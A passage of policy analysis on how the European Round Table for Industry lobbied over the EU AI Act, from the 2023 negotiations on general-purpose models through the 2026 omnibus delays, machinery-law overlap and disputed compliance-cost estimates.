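Campaigners blamed the deadlock on large American technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The group also obtained minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not" the technology. The ERT made the same argument in its expert paper that month.

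Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), an appeal issued on the day of the December talks, blamed this lobbying for the turnaround by the French, German and Italian governments. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, also urged the three governments not to give in to the industry's claims and called the choice between innovation and regulation false.

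The meeting counts are good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence that American companies changed the governments' minds, since France and Germany had their own developers to protect. A shared argument also does not prove coordination. As a seller of AI, Microsoft wanted fewer duties, while many ERT members were buyers, which is probably why the ERT added its demand for information.

*Byte by byte* does not name the ERT, but the ERT had plenty of its own access to the Commission. LobbyFacts' *European Round Table for Industry (ERT)* lists 102 meetings, in register data that end in September 2021. Two document requests by Lora Verheecke, neither of which mentions AI, concern later meetings with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 25 October 2022 (Verheecke, in *Meeting between Ursula von der Leyen and European Round Table for Industry*) and with Vestager on 30 November 2022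 (Verheecke (2022), in *Meeting between Margrethe Vestager and European Round Table for Industry (ERT)*).

Von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, both spoke at the Stuttgart plenary on 12 or 13 November, within three days of the walkout, while Scholz's government was helping to block the rules. In its public statement, the ERT listed six topics of discussion, from competitiveness to EU enlargement, but not AI. In its letter to Jourová, however, the ERT wrote that members had discussed AI "in-depth" at the meeting. Neither text shows that anyone raised foundation models with Scholz or von der Leyen.

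### The December deal

By late November, the text under negotiation was already fairly close to the final law. A note from the Council of the European Union, dated 28 November, listed the same basic duties for all GPAI providers as the final Act, plus a duty to evaluate their models. A model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would be presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", one of the grounds for classing it as a systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. IAPP reported that by 7 December negotiators had provisionally agreed on rules for GPAI, including a Commission list of models with systemic risk.

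The final Act is lighter than the November draft for ordinary models and stricter for large ones. It requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, only for models with systemic risk. But it lowers the threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the earlier figure, so more models cross it. Providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance, which resembles the three governments' proposal, but the law sets the duties and the Commission can fine providers that break them.

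The ERT's March request that the Act leave out GPAI therefore failed completely, as the Act has a chapter on it. The Act does follow a risk-based approach, which the ERT requested in July, in that it imposes more duties where it presumes more risk. But it judges a GPAI model's risk mainly by the model's capabilities rather than its use, which is not what the ERT had intended. The ERT's November objection to stricter duties failed for the largest models, though most other providers have only documentation duties. The negotiators ignored its warning against a "rush" and finished two weeks later.

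The ERT got most of the information duty it wanted, though the Spanish draft already contained a version of it before the ERT wrote. Providers must give companies that build a model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits and comply with the Act. This includes information about the training data, but the full evaluation results go to the authorities on request. The duty exempts open-source models without systemic risk and does not extend to deployers, whom the ERT had wanted to include. A software company that builds a hiring tool on a language model can therefore demand information from the model's maker, but a carmaker that buys the tool has to rely on what the software company passes on.

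## From asking for guidance to asking for delay, 2023–2026

In July 2023 the ERT wanted time for companies to comply with the AI Act, but by March 2026 it wanted the EU to have time to rewrite the Act.

ERT made the first request in *Views of the European Round Table for Industry* (2023), its letter to Vestager. Van Boxmeer and Klein asked for a transition period of at least 36 months so that standards bodies could develop the necessary standards and companies could build them into products. The negotiators gave 36 months to high-risk AI in regulated products but only 24 to Annex III systems. The companies that got the longer period had the better case for it, because redesigning a machine around a new standard usually takes longer than updating software.

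### Standards and guidance, 2024–2025

In July 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force, the ERT published *The Digital Transformation of Industry*. The paper asked for standards and guidelines "while leaving enough time for companies to prepare", but it named no period and did not ask for a delay. It called for "clear and stringent" implementation, yet urged the Commission to take "a lenient and practical approach" to deciding which systems are high-risk. Lenient guidance would have given the ERT part of the reduction in the high-risk category that it had failed to get in the negotiations.

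The 2024 report draws on a Capgemini Research Institute survey that February of 1,800 executives in 30 European countries. Capgemini's head, Ezzat, chaired the ERT's digital committee and wrote the foreword. Capgemini makes its money from companies' spending on digital technology, so it had an interest in the report's message. The AI chapter gives one survey result, that 57% of executives ranked AI among their top technology investments for the next 12–18 months. This is evidence of enthusiasm for AI but doesn't measure the cost of the Act. Still, two months after the political deal, the prospect of the law had evidently not put most of these executives off.

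In its March 2025 paper *Harnessing Generative AI for Europe's Industrial Future*, the ERT asked for consistent application of the Act across the EU and "swift and clarifying guidance", for example on high-risk systems. It also asked that codes of practice add nothing to the Act's requirements, a request that mattered most for the GPAI code, which experts were then drafting. Its recommendations on the Act did not include a delay. The ERT listed legal uncertainty as one of twelve barriers to scaling up generative AI, alongside high costs, unreliable output and a lack of skills, but did not estimate how much it mattered. It also acknowledged that many companies had procedures for assessing AI risks before the Act existed.

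The ERT is not known to have asked for a delay at any point in 2025, including when 21 of its members met von der Leyen on 15 September. In *Europe's business leaders meet President von der Leyen* (2025), the ERT calls simpler digital rules "paramount" and looks forward to the Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, but does not ask for the Act to be paused. The day after the meeting, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had been one of its main topics, called for a pause so that the EU could first assess the law's drawbacks (Kroet and Genovese, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, 2025).

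A survey of ERT members that October comes closest to a collective opinion. *CEO Confidence Still Wavering, Investments Stalled, EU Reforms in the Spotlight* (Fiorito, 2025) reports answers from 51 of 54 members. Close to two-thirds put revisiting EU legislation that hampers "advanced technologies (e.g., AI)" among their five priorities for the EU. The answer option was worded as if such legislation exists and did not name the AI Act, so members may equally have been thinking of data protection law. The survey also found that 24% planned to invest less in Europe, but it asked only about trade relations between the EU, the United States and China as possible reasons.

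### The "clock-stop" letter

The best-known call for delay came from a different group. On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised "grace period"*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published the letter and now lists 58 signatories. The signatories wanted to postpone the high-risk rules as well as the GPAI duties, which were due to start a month later although the code of practice was still unpublished. The two years would give companies time to comply and the EU time for "further simplification of the new rules". The ERT had not asked for time to simplify the rules in 2023.

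Four signatories were ERT members:

- Guillaume Faury of Airbus
- Ola Källenius of Mercedes-Benz
- Roy Jakobs of Philips
- Patrick Pouyanné of TotalEnergies

All four appear in the ERT's May 2025 leaflet and in its August 2025 membership list (ERT, 2025). Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the chip-equipment maker ASML, also signed, but the ERT member was ASML's chairman, Nils Andersen. Van Boxmeer and Ezzat did not sign, and neither did any of the ERT members who had signed the executives' open letter of 2023.

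This was not an ERT letter, since only four of about 60 members signed it. But the signatories included prominent members, as Faury, Jakobs and Pouyanné belonged to the delegation that met von der Leyen in September.

The Commission refused the next day. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", because Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law. According to a journalist at the briefing, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said in an interview that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final, but the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026. Regnier said the standards "will be ready when they will be ready" and did not dispute the date.

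On 9 July, 43 associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, also wrote to the Commission, asking it not to postpone or reopen the Act. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* quotes their objection to deregulation without "credible evidence that this would be necessary or effective".

As late as 22 September, a Commission official told members of Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. This partial delay fell short of an overall moratorium, but it is hard to reconcile with what Regnier had said in July.

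### Late standards and the 24 months

The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards and other support. In a March 2026 expert paper, the ERT called this delay "constructive" but too modest (ERT, 2026). Annex III systems would have had six months to comply once the support was ready, but the ERT wanted standards adopted at least 12 months before the rules applied. It also asked for a 24-month postponement of the Act's "remaining provisions" while the EU carried out a comprehensive review and prepared "a revised European AI framework".

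The 12-month request has a strong justification. A manufacturer of industrial presses, for example, might add a camera with an AI model that stops the press when it detects a hand. If the company tests the detector before a harmonised standard for accuracy exists, it may have to repeat the tests or redesign the product when the standard appears. National authorities and the bodies that carry out external checks were also late, and a company that needs such a check cannot sell its product until a body is authorised to do it.

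If the standards had arrived in the summer of 2026, though, the press maker would still have had about 12 months to prepare, since its rules were to start in August 2027. The problem was urgent for companies selling Annex III systems, such as hiring software, because they would have received the standards at about the time they had to comply.

Late standards therefore justified postponing the Annex III rules by roughly a year, but not postponing all the remaining rules, including the duty to disclose deepfakes, by 24 months. The ERT relied on the planned review to justify that longer, broader delay. Postponing rules that the EU is about to repeal makes sense because it spares companies the expense of complying, but the ERT did not name any high-risk duty that the review should remove.

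Delay also harms people such as job applicants. Until the rules apply, they have to rely on data protection and discrimination law, and providers of hiring software need not meet the Act's requirements on data, documentation or human oversight. Some of this protection is lost for longer than the delay lasts. Under Recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules start can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Hiring software changes often, so many of these exemptions may be short, but a later start date lets more systems qualify.

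Postponement is also unfair to companies that prepared on time. A provider that hired compliance staff and tested its data to meet the August 2026 deadline has already borne costs that slower competitors can put off. It keeps some of the benefit, since customers may prefer a well-documented product, but it has less reason to believe the next deadline the EU sets.

The legislators chose fixed dates instead of linking the dates to readiness, as the Commission had proposed, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates at least let companies plan. They also avoid giving the company experts who help write European standards a reason to finish late.

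| | Act as passed in 2024 | With the 36 months the ERT requested in 2023 | With the 24-month postponement it requested in 2026 | Adopted omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under the final Annex I | 2 August 2027 | August 2027 | August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates fall 40 and 48 months after the Act entered into force, so companies now have more time than the ERT wanted in 2023. In 2026 the ERT asked for a 24-month delay, and it got 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 for products.

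The European Parliament and Council did not adopt the Round Table's condition on standards, which would have required the standards for Annex III systems to be in place by 2 December 2026. They ask only that the Commission have standards, guidance and other support ready "in due time".

The legislators also did not postpone the Act's other remaining provisions by two years. They gave providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 four extra months to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. The omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It weakened the duty on AI literacy, so that companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

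### One machine, two laws

On 12 March 2026 the ERT and 47 other organisations sent Parliament and the Council a letter, DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They complained that manufacturers would have to prove compliance twice, under the AI Act and under the safety laws for their products.

EU machinery law already requires the press maker to assess the danger to workers' hands, keep a technical file and, for some machines, obtain an outside check. If the hand detector is high-risk AI, the Act adds requirements on risk management, documentation and quality control. Two sets of inspectors might ask for the same information in different forms, or the two laws might require different tests of the same part.

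The final Annex I listed machinery law in Section A, where the Act's requirements apply directly, in addition to existing safety law. The 48 organisations wanted every sector in Section A moved to Section B, which covers cars, trains and aircraft. The Act applies to Section B sectors only through their own rules.

The two laws require partly different checks. A traditional machinery check might establish that the press stops fast enough once the detector sends its signal, while the Act's data requirements cover matters such as whether the training images included gloved hands and hands with dark skin. The European Parliament and Council made this point in the omnibus, adding that manufacturers may build the assessment of AI risks into the systems they already use for risk and quality management. The person working at the press needs one of the laws to cover the training images, but it matters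 little which. The danger of Section B is that the Act may stop applying directly before the safety law covers those images.

In its own paper that month, the ERT made a smaller demand than the one it signed. It asked for a "streamlined interaction" between the Act and the Section A laws, mentioning medical devices and machinery, but did not ask to move any of them.

The legislators granted the bigger demand only for machinery. The Commission must write the Act's main high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028, when high-risk AI in other products has to comply. The press maker will still have to meet these requirements, but under one law. Until machinery standards for AI exist, it may use the standards written for the Act.

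Medical devices, which matter to Philips, stayed in Section A. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed a separate health package that would have moved them out, and DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) called this a precedent for other products. The sectors remaining in Section A got a provision closer to the ERT's own wording. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit individual requirements of the Act because a product law already protects people at least as well.

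The omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", on which the ERT had asked for guidance. Software that only improves a machine's performance or convenience no longer counts as having a safety function. Such software is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

### What compliance costs, and for whom

The joint statement puts the initial cost of compliance at up to €319,000 for a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) that develops a high-risk system, plus up to €150,000 a year. It also cites "further studies" with an estimate of €600,000, or 30–40% of an SME's profit. Both estimates, which DigitalEurope sources in a footnote, are less reliable than they appear.

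The €319,000 is an upper figure from the impact assessment for the Commission's original proposal. The legislators later softened the data requirement and exempted listed systems that perform only narrow tasks, so the Act they passed should be somewhat cheaper to comply with.

The "further studies" are one study, which R. Kilian, L. Jäck and D. Ebel wrote for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute in March 2025. General Catalyst leads the coalition behind the "clock-stop" letter, and Robert Kilian of the German AI Association, presumably the same Kilian, signed it. The study is therefore hardly independent of the campaign for delay, though that does not make the figure wrong.

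The €600,000 estimate includes more than €200,000 for outside certification. Providers of most Annex III systems may do their own assessments, so a company selling hiring software could leave out a third of the total. The estimate also includes about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, which is a running cost rather than an initial one. If €600,000 is 30–40% of yearly profit, the company makes a profit of only €1.5–2 million a year. For a company that size, the cost of complying with the Act could well determine whether a product is worth launching.

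ERT companies are much larger. By the ERT's round figures, they have average revenues of about €50 billion and each spend about €2 billion a year on research and development. One system at €600,000 would cost such a company roughly 0.001% of its revenue. A large manufacturer may have many high-risk systems, but even a hundred at the full price would cost €60 million, or 3% of its yearly research budget. The true figure would probably be lower, since one compliance department can serve many products and the supplier bears most of the work for systems that the company merely uses.

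The omnibus helps small companies more directly than a delay could. It lets all SMEs use a simplified form of quality management that the Act had reserved for the very smallest companies. A delay postpones compliance costs for companies of every size, but reduces them only if standards that arrive in the meantime make compliance cheaper.
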